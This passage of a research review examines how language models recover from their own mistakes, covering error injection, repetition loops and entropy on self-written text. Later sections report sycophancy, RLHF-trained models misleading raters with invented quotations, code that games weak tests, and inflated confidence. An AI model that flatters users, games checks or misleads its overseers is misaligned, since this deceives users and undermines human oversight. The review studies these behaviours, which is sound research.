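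Irrelevant text did more harm than expected. When Serval inserted a block of unrelated prose and invented codes before each record, the counter failed at some point in all 20 runs, and on one of the computers 5,072 of the 8,000 counts were wrong. The sums and copied codes did not clearly get worse. Even adding a useful list of the codes the model had already seen broke the counter in every run. In a later test with irrelevant text, the counter made an error in 15 of 20 runs without the correct reminder and in none with it.

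These first errors came from the prompt, not from the model's earlier mistakes, but the counter rarely recovered once they had occurred. Very few initial errors can therefore lead to the same final count of wrong replies. Serval's main tests used one modest-sized model, compressed to run on ordinary computers, and he did not vary its training.

### Teaching recovery with invented mistakes

If models recover badly because they have seen few corrections, an obvious remedy is to show them more. Zhang and colleagues had proposed fine-tuning on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the right solution. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a very similar method in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. Developers of self-driving cars had already used a similar idea, shifting the camera's position at random during training so that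 the system learned to steer back into its lane.

Wu and colleagues used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct worked solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of solutions contained one to four invented mistakes.

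The researchers replaced one correct step in a solution with an invented mistake. In a multiplication, for example, the solution contained 9872 + 86380 = 106252, then a statement that this was a mistake, then the correct sum, 96252. The model learned to predict the statement and the correction. Wu and colleagues excluded the wrong step from the loss so that the model would not learn to make the mistake. The training signal therefore came from a known correct solution and did not involve human preferences.

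Accuracy improved little. On multiplication, every model gained less than five percentage points over the copies trained on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about ten points, and Gemma did not improve.

Wu and colleagues cut solutions off right after the first mistake and let the trained models continue. Some of these mistakes were invented by the same program that generated the mistakes in the training data. Others were natural mistakes, made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99% of the invented mistakes but only 40% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, it recognized 94% of the invented mistakes and 8% of the natural ones. Gemma recognized 83% of the invented mistakes on multiplication and 20% of the natural ones.

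The natural mistakes were themselves familiar. Wu and colleagues took 100 of each model's natural multiplication mistakes and had the program generate 10,000 possible mistakes at the same point in each solution. At least 95% of the natural mistakes matched one of the generated mistakes digit for digit.

The planted and natural mistakes occurred at different kinds of steps. The program planted mistakes at random steps, often ones the model would have got right, so the model could detect that something was wrong. Natural mistakes occur at steps that are hard for the model, and the weakness that causes them also makes them hard to detect or repair. This would explain why the models often reported a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. However, the natural mistakes came from a closely related model, not the one under test, so the results may not exactly match how a model handles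 its own mistakes.

Planted-error experiments in general will overestimate how well models recover in ordinary use if models catch artificial errors more easily than natural ones. For example, planting "Sydney" in the answer of a model that reliably names Canberra as Australia's capital tests how it reacts to an obvious error, but reveals little about a model that would have written "Sydney" by itself.

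Wu and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn from the mistakes it actually makes, which is also the principle behind DAgger. They see this as a reason reinforcement learning has been effective at teaching self-correction. But they trained no model with reinforcement learning, so although one alternative failed in their experiment, they didn't test whether reinforcement learning would have succeeded on these tasks.

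In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach models to recognize and correct their own errors. They based the reward on checks of the models' answers, not on human preferences. They also found that training on stored mistakes can lead to poor self-correction if those mistakes differ from the ones the model later makes. Wu and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because their stored mistakes covered nearly all the natural ones and the training still failed to transfer.

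### Practice in continuing from failed answers

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, explain why RLVR gives a model little practice with mistakes it rarely makes. In a common version of RLVR, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the average of the 16. If all 16 are correct, none is above average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will get all 16 answers right 85% of the time.

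Kim and colleagues' remedy is to start training from a model's rare wrong answers. They had the model answer each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, 128 times. On 2,147 problems it was right between 121 and 127 times. They took one wrong answer to each of these, cut it off partway through, and added the first part to the prompt. They chose the cut so that the model would reach the correct result about half the time from that point. They then trained the model as usual, with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct and not on human preferences.

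The starting model, which Kim and colleagues call "Base", is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This small model had already learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek's R1, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense. The experiment therefore shows what further RLVR does to a reasoning model, but it doesn't measure the full effect of post-training on a pretrained model.

The new method raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RLVR on the same 2,147 problems, without the failed beginnings, reached only 40.7%. But ordinary RLVR on an equal number of harder problems, which the starting model solved about half the time, reached 44.0%.

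The models with similar overall accuracy behaved very differently when continuing from the start of a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues selected 131 problems on which every model had given both right and wrong answers. They took one of each model's wrong answers, kept the first 30%, and had the model finish it 32 times. They did the same with right answers. The table shows how often the models then reached the correct result.

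| Further training | From the question alone | After 30% of a wrong answer | After 30% of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("Base") | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| RLVR on easy problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| RLVR on harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings, cut for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed beginnings, cut at the halfway point | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

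RLVR on harder problems made the model more accurate from the question alone but no better at finishing after a bad start. It scored two points lower after a bad start, but with 131 problems and one wrong answer for each, that difference could easily be chance. The result fits the theory, which allows training to lower the error rate e without improving the recovery rate r. It also qualifies Wu and colleagues' conclusion, because on-policy training was not enough here to improve recovery unless the model also visited the failed beginnings often.

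The two models trained on failed beginnings did much better after a wrong beginning, but they also gained less from a correct one. The starting model's success rate was 32 points higher after a correct beginning than after a wrong one, while the gap for the model in the last row was about 16 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from relying less on anything already written, rather than from getting better at telling correct beginnings from wrong ones.

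The test is an imperfect measure of recovery. The first 30% of an answer that ends badly may not contain a mistake yet, so some models may have avoided an error instead of repairing one. Each model also started from its own wrong answers, and some models' answers may have been easier to recover from than others'. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, set the number of errors and gave every model the same kind of history.

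Accuracy stopped improving after 600 training steps, perhaps because the model no longer made the mistakes in the stored answer beginnings. When Kim and colleagues collected new wrong answers from the improved model and trained it for another 600 steps, average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 45.0%. The gain is small, but it fits the view that training works best on a model's current mistakes.

The same method could in principle work with RLHF, by having the model continue from its failed answers and using a reward model to score the results. The program in Kim and colleagues' experiment checked only the final answer, so a clumsy correction received the same reward as a flawless solution. With a reward model, the effect would again depend on whether answers that correct an error score higher than answers that defend it.

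## How trained models process their own text, and why text repeats

Repetition is the simplest failure in which a model's earlier output makes its next mistake more likely. Researchers can detect it by counting identical phrases, without judging whether the text is true. Most early studies used models without post-training, so they show how base models behave when processing their own text.

### Loops in early base models

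In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a base model with about 760 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| How the sampler picked tokens | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|
| Always the top token (greedy) | 73.7% |
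| From the top 40, at temperature 0.7 | 8.9% |
| From all tokens, at temperature 0.9 | 0.7% |
| From all tokens, at temperature 1 | 0.2% |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.3% |

Every row used the same weights, so a base model's loop rate depends heavily on the sampler. Sampling from all tokens avoided loops but often produced incoherent text, because the many unlikely tokens add up to a substantial share of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. When that total was 95%, 0.4% of outputs were repetitive.

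Greedy text is also far more predictable than human writing. At a typical step, GPT-2's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens in human text, but only 1.5 in its own greedy text.

Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by repeating single sentences up to 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model. More than 90% of a sentence's tokens were more probable in its second occurrence than in its first, and their average probability kept rising with further repeats until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the rise was faster for sentences to which the model already assigned high probability, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

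In the recovery model, this means the recovery rate r falls the longer a loop lasts. Suppose the chance of leaving a loop is 50% after the first repeat and halves after each further one. Then 29% of loops would never end. If the chance stayed constant, even at 5%, every loop would end if the model wrote for long enough.

Loops are much easier to prevent at the start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) changed only the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's top two candidates, and then let the model continue. The loop rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

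In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) asked whether loops begin with an earlier mistake. In their tests, about 93% of GPT-2's greedy outputs looped. They compared 50 passages GPT-2 wrote before looping with the real continuations, and could tell which was which 78% of the time (guessing would give 50%). GPT-2's internal activations also moved away from those produced by real text. After the loop began, repetition reinforced itself. When Chiang and Chen inserted a real sentence once, twice or three times, the overlap between that sentence and GPT-2's next words rose from 0.15 to 0.33 to 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

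They conclude that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Their evidence shows that unnatural text comes before loops, but greedy decoding could produce both. With sampling, GPT-2 still continued from its own prefixes but looped less than 1% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that the self-recovery experiments by He and colleagues also used sampling, which lets a model leave the repeated sentence by chance. This may explain why the models in those experiments returned to reasonable prose.

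Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed repetition to the next-token loss and added a penalty for repeated tokens. Xu and colleagues found that models trained with this penalty still showed the self-reinforcing effect. They instead trained a model on artificially repeated sentences to give each repeat a lower probability than the last. This reduced repeated sentences in text generated by greedy decoding from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

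Practice on artificial repetition helped with natural repetition, but in Wu and colleagues' work, practice on artificial arithmetic mistakes barely helped with natural ones. A likely reason is that a repeated sentence is visible in the context whoever wrote it, while detecting a wrong sum requires recalculating it.

### Loops after post-training

Post-training has not removed loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues (*Circular Reasoning*, 2026) wrote 700 problems likely to cause loops, including long divisions, square roots to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. They distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Their results include three models in both base and post-trained versions.

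| Model and type of post-training | Base: numerical | Base: statement | Post-trained: numerical | Post-trained: statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 13.5% | 2.1% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 20.6% | 1.7% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 20.6% | 0.2% | 22.0% | 5.4% |

All three post-trained models looped more in total than their base versions. Instruction tuning eliminated Gemma's statement loops, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3 had many more of them. But DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen3-8B looped less in total, on 15.4% of the problems, against 22.3% for Qwen's base model.

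These rates overstate how often loops occur in ordinary use. On two established benchmarks, none of the six models in the table looped on more than 3.3% of problems. Some numerical loops may also be correct, since a long division can produce a repeating decimal. And reasoning models usually write more, which gives them more chances to loop. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three measures of looping mostly tracked the length of the text, so it dropped a claim that fine-tuning had made its model loop 29 times less.

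Leading commercial models of 2025 did better on Duan and colleagues' problems but still looped. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and nearly all of these loops were in numbers. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop by Gemini 2.5 Pro in the coding tool Cursor but describes such cases as uncommon.

Statement loops often begin as attempts at recovery. Duan and colleagues found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before these loops, as the model repeatedly tried and failed to solve the problem. At first the model repeated the same ideas in different words. Then it began to repeat the text itself, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities dropped almost to zero. A simple classifier that read the model's activations gave early warning of 64% to 76% of these loops, but it also wrongly flagged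 24% to 34% of normal answers. Teaching a model to recheck its work therefore doesn't guarantee that it will recover, because it can get stuck repeating the check.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace many loops to imperfect imitation. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. When they gave QwQ-32B the text that the small model had written just before one loop, it continued without looping, so in that case the loop depended on which model continued the text.

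They reproduced the problem with a small transformer trained on records of walks through a maze. At a junction with five corridors, the walker took the correct one 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. The transformer could not learn which corridor was correct, so it should spread the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single move, so greedy decoding should choose it repeatedly, and the trained model did loop this way.

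In another version, the walker chose corridors at random until it reached the goal. With greedy decoding, the trained model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Its second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same 60% of the time, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying its earlier choice. So a model can repeat a mistake because it has a stable preference for it, even if the earlier mistake did not cause the later one. Copying did make loops harder to leave when Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the training data. With one such walk in every thousand examples, the probability of going back rose towards 100% as a loop continued.

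None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, but preference training was not the only difference between those models and the reasoning models. The most direct evidence on preference training comes from *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a study of a 27-billion-parameter model that reads and writes text byte by byte. DPO reduced repetition and similar faults from 11.9% of samples to 7.7%, and extra fine-tuning with two rounds of DPO reduced them to 0.2%. But DPO lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the extra fine-tuning restored it only to 92.7%. The paper reports that repetition persisted in a later version of the model.

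Developers can instead apply a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable if they have already appeared. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the penalty lowered the base model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and the fine-tuned model's by 9.7. The paper attributes the larger drop to the fine-tuned model's use of repetition in its reasoning. A penalty can also block useful repetition outside loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that under a strong penalty, 22 of one model's 30 attempts to write a program ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax.

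### Lower entropy on the model's own text

Loops show how a model responds to text that it has already repeated. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how models respond to their own text when nothing has gone wrong. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −∑ p log p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. H is zero when the model is certain of the next token. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote chat answers, its median entropy was 0.02 nats. On web text without a chat template it was 1.74 nats, the same as for a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens. These texts differ in subject and format, however, as well as in who wrote them.

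To test the effect of authorship, G. and Lindsey had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes. Each model then read all the answers as if they were its own turn in the conversation. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's writing were simply easier to predict, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

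The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero in models with about 2 billion. According to the paper's abstract, a model's entropy on its own text is a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text "across model families and size classes", but the comparison by size doesn't support this for the smallest models.

The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all the answers. But the chat version wrote the "own" answers in this test, so the result doesn't show how a base model responds to its own text. G. and Lindsey tested that with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by having each checkpoint read its own output and other models' answers.

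| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After SFT | Lower entropy than on other text | Higher entropy than on other text |
| After DPO | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After RLVR | Gap widens | Gap widens more |

Neither SFT nor DPO trained Olmo on text it was generating at the time, yet the gap had appeared in every format before RLVR began. G. and Lindsey hypothesize that training on assistant turns makes a model more confident in those turns, so it assigns higher probability to its own tokens, which makes it more confident still. None of these training stages was RLHF in the original sense.

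Both the model and the text it read changed from one checkpoint to the next. If post-training made Olmo's answers easier for any model to predict, Olmo's entropy on them would fall even if it processed them no differently from other text. The comparison among five chat models guards against this explanation, but it didn't include Olmo's checkpoints.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

G. and Lindsey next looked for the cause of the lower entropy. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one at 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats. If the sampler draws tokens at temperature 1, their average surprise equals the entropy H.

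They fixed a context, added tokens from different ranks in the model's predictions, and recorded how the entropy changed at the next position. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(change in H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + b

The slope a describes how strongly the model responds to a token that is more or less surprising than expected. It was similar for the base model on web text and for the chat model on web text and in chat format. The intercept b is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. It was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative for the chat model in chat format.

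As an example, let the entropy be 1 nat, with invented values of a = 0.2 and, in chat format, b = −0.3. After a token with a surprise of 1, entropy falls to 0.7 in chat format but stays at 1 on web text, where b is zero. After a token with a surprise of 2, it falls to 0.9 in chat format and rises to 1.2 on web text. In chat format, a token would need a surprise of 2.5 to keep the entropy at 1. Because the intercept b is negative, the chat model becomes more certain after a typical token and less certain only after an unusually surprising one.

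G. and Lindsey measured the chat intercept only at the start of an answer. The first word may determine much of what follows, so part of the effect may come from that position rather than from chat format in general.

The slope may also be linked to loops, though G. and Lindsey didn't test this. A low temperature favours tokens that are less surprising than average, which should reduce entropy even without a negative intercept. The base model's entropy did fall during low-temperature generation and stayed about flat at temperature 1. Greedy decoding could therefore make a model steadily more certain before any phrase repeats.

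To test whether surprise causes changes in entropy, they averaged the model's internal activations after tokens of similar surprise, then pushed its activations in new contexts towards one of these averages. Pushing towards low surprise reduced the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards high surprise increased it. Pushing towards averages based on entropy instead had almost no effect, so the result wasn't just a consequence of disturbing the network. The experiment shows that a signal for surprise can change the model's confidence, but not how much of the difference in confidence between its own text and other text comes from that signal.

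### Openings that don't match the question

A chat model may also settle on a subject before it starts writing. When given an open request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the chat version of Llama chose the same subject much more often than the base version did. G. and Lindsey then started the answer with the words "Haggis is" as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's turn. The model had written the same words itself when asked to describe haggis. They compared the entropy of the rest of the answer after the open request with its entropy after the haggis request.

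In all eight subject areas, the chat model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the open request. (This is reversed in one sentence of the paper, but the figure caption and discussion both match the direction given here.) The base model showed the opposite pattern. Because the opening was the same in both cases, the chat model was responding to how well the opening fitted the request, not to an unfamiliar style.

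G. and Lindsey also told Llama that someone else might have written the start of its answer, and asked it to judge whether this had happened. In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that the opening wasn't its own. The researchers then replaced the attention layers' key and value vectors for the user's request with those from the request about haggis. Llama's verdict switched to "not prefilled", even when they did this after the answer was complete. The part of the change along the directions for entropy and surprise didn't affect the verdict. A model's explicit report about its text therefore seems to depend on a different mechanism from its change in confidence, and one could detect a foreign passage when the other doesn't.

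### The problem with planted errors

G. and Lindsey did not test mistakes, so any conclusion about errors is inferred from their results. Surprise depends on what a model expected, not on what is true. Suppose three models' answers each name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The first model had learned this error and gave "Sydney" a probability of 95%. The second gave it 24% and happened to sample it. The third gave it 0.1%, but an experimenter inserted it. The surprise is 0.05, 1.4 and 6.9 nats, respectively. The answer is wrong in all three cases, but the first model may continue confidently while the third may become less certain.

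Tests with planted errors could therefore be misleading about how models treat errors they make themselves. If greater uncertainty leads a model to reconsider, the test will overestimate recovery, which is one possible reading of Wu and colleagues' results. If greater uncertainty instead makes the next token more likely to be wrong, the test will overestimate the harm. Some of the lost accuracy on the running total could then be a response to text the model didn't write rather than to the error itself.

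This matters most when researchers compare training stages. The same planted mistake may be plausible under a base model but very improbable under its chat version, so a difference in what follows could reflect that improbability instead of a change in the ability to recover. Researchers could reduce the problem by planting wrong tokens whose probability is similar across checkpoints. They could also let each checkpoint continue from its own mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did, but then the errors would differ between checkpoints.

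The size of the distortion in current systems is unknown. G. and Lindsey ran several of their experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and note that all their models were well behind the frontier and that their prompts were simple. They did not test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with large amounts of material from tools and documents.

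## What human raters and reward models reward

Whether RLHF helps or harms a model's ability to recover from errors depends on what raters choose and what the reward model learns from their choices. Researchers have found that raters or reward models favor agreement, confident wording, length and familiar phrasing. Each of these preferences may lead a model to make new errors, make its existing errors harder to spot, or change only its style.

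Agreement with the user is the best-studied behavior that raters and reward models reward, and researchers have traced it from the ratings through the reward model to the trained model's answers.

### Agreement in the ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

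P(a preferred to b) = σ( ∑ αᵢφᵢ )

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer a has more of feature i, −1 if answer b has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. αᵢ is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With other features held equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently among the most predictive features. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed their probability of choosing an answer by more than about six percentage points.

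Under the formula for the optimal policy, even a bias of that size can have a large effect. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, a model that agreed half the time before training on feedback would agree 92% of the time afterward, at β = 0.1. This assumes that the answers differ only in agreement. When the user is wrong, an agreeing answer is also less truthful, which lowers its reward.

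Sharma and colleagues' regression doesn't separate users who are right from users who are wrong, and agreeing with a correct user isn't sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it, using hh-rlhf and two other datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

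| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf: crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. In hh-rlhf, much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple account that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. But a model trained mostly on valid claims could learn that agreement is rewarded and then agree with invalid claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' averages also don't control for other qualities of the answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues' regression did, so part of each gap may reflect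 something other than agreement.

### From ratings to rewards

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which ratings lead to a reward for agreement. They take a prompt that expresses a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For each pair made of one answer of each kind, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. The bias in the ratings is then

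B = average of log( P/(1 − P) )

over such pairs, drawn from the reference model's answers. If the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive.

B can be negative even when raters favour the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. B is then about −0.11, because the strong preference against the agreeing answer in the tenth pair outweighs the slight preference for it in the other nine.

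Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user object to the first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

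The way an answer corrects the user also matters. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and scored the answers with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder.

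These figures come from a severe test, because a reward model picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. They show what might happen with a very persuasive model rather than what raters usually see.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this idea. But the evidence is weak, because the gap for all claims was larger in hh-rlhf and the datasets differ in many other ways.

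### From rewards to answers

A reward for agreement changes the optimal policy by an amount that Shapira and colleagues also derive. If the reference model agrees with a false claim with probability p, then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy on that prompt increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the reference model almost never agrees with the claim, which leaves training little to amplify.

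Average rewards determine the direction of the change when the KL penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can reverse it when the penalty is weak. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every correction earns a reward of 0.6. The most persuasive tenth of agreeing answers earn 1.2 and the rest earn 0.4, for an average of 0.48. At β = 1, the optimal model agrees 18.7% of the time. At β = 0.2, it agrees 36.9% of the time, and most of those answers are the persuasive kind.

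Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which Kirk and colleagues had used with N set to 16, to test whether sycophancy increases or decreases. It increased with N on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and decreased on the others. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than the SFT model.

Sharma and colleagues had found a less consistent pattern. Claude 2 tailored its feedback more to the user's tastes and repeated more of the user's mistakes as reinforcement learning went on. But when they used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT probably contributed.

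Sycophancy can make a model give wrong answers that it wouldn't give if the user expressed no opinion. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. This matters for training models to recover from errors, because a model that apologises may be abandoning a correct answer. The tests compared finished assistants, so they can't show how much of the behaviour came from RLHF.

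Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such agreement is β log(m₁/m₀), or 0.17 in the example at β = 0.2. They prove that this penalty changes the RLHF optimum as little as possible, but do not test it in training. The method needs a detector to identify when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

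Automated judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a language model as the judge. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the grading rules stressed values such as empathy and social harmony than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

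### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error, even when the user has expressed no opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for that choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

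All three versions of the training raised the share of answers that people approved but barely changed the share that were correct. The table also shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward during training | Approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
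| Reward model trained on judgments of this reading task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program passes the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover the same questions, so they show old errors becoming more persuasive rather than new errors. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, which made the error easy to spot. After training, it defended the wrong option consistently, often with invented quotations or statistics. The programs written after training were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote but failed the full set of tests.

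Of everything raters saw in these studies, the contradictory arguments come closest to an answer that changes course. Raters took the contradiction as a sign of a mistake. If they treat an honest correction the same way, training on their judgments would lower the recovery rate r. Wen and colleagues did not test this, since they showed raters no answers in which an error was followed by an open correction.

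In the programming experiment, an automatic check supplied the reward, so the result is closer to RLVR with a weak verifier than to the usual RLHF. The check used the two simplest tests, which Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how the students judged programs. The result shows that an automatic check, like a human rater, can reward answers that merely look right.

The training setup had more serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading model received only a short opening section of each passage during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, with none of the passage. Because the model could not learn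 to find the right answer and the reward models could not check it, there was little left to reward except persuasive writing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in their reproduction of the original experiment it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't get more accurate, but not why the original training made it slightly less accurate.

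Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. They don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because developers would normally give both models the text that the question is about.

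### Confident answers

A rater may take confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models also favor confidence. It compared two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave more reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the dataset marked the answer as worse.

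Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. An SFT version of Llama 3 8B used a wide range of scores, while its PPO version gave mostly high ones. An SFT model from another family and its DPO version differed in the same way. In their main experiments, PPO generally made answers more accurate but made the confidence scores less reliable. A model can therefore give fewer wrong answers while its confidence scores become less useful for spotting the ones that remain.

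If a model gives the same wrong answer but raises its stated confidence from 5 to 9, it has added a false claim about its own reliability, so the change is more than stylistic. However, the evidence is about the confidence a model states in words, which can differ from the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

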